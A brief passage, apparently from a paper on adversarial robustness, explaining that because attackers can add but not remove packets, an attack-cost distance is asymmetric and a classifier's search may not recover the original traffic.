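Real traffic may not meet the theorem's conditions either. An attacker can often add packets or delays but cannot remove packets that the attack needs. If a distance counts only the changes an attacker can make, the distance from the original input to the altered one differs from the distance back, so the classifier's search may not be able to reach the original from the altered input.
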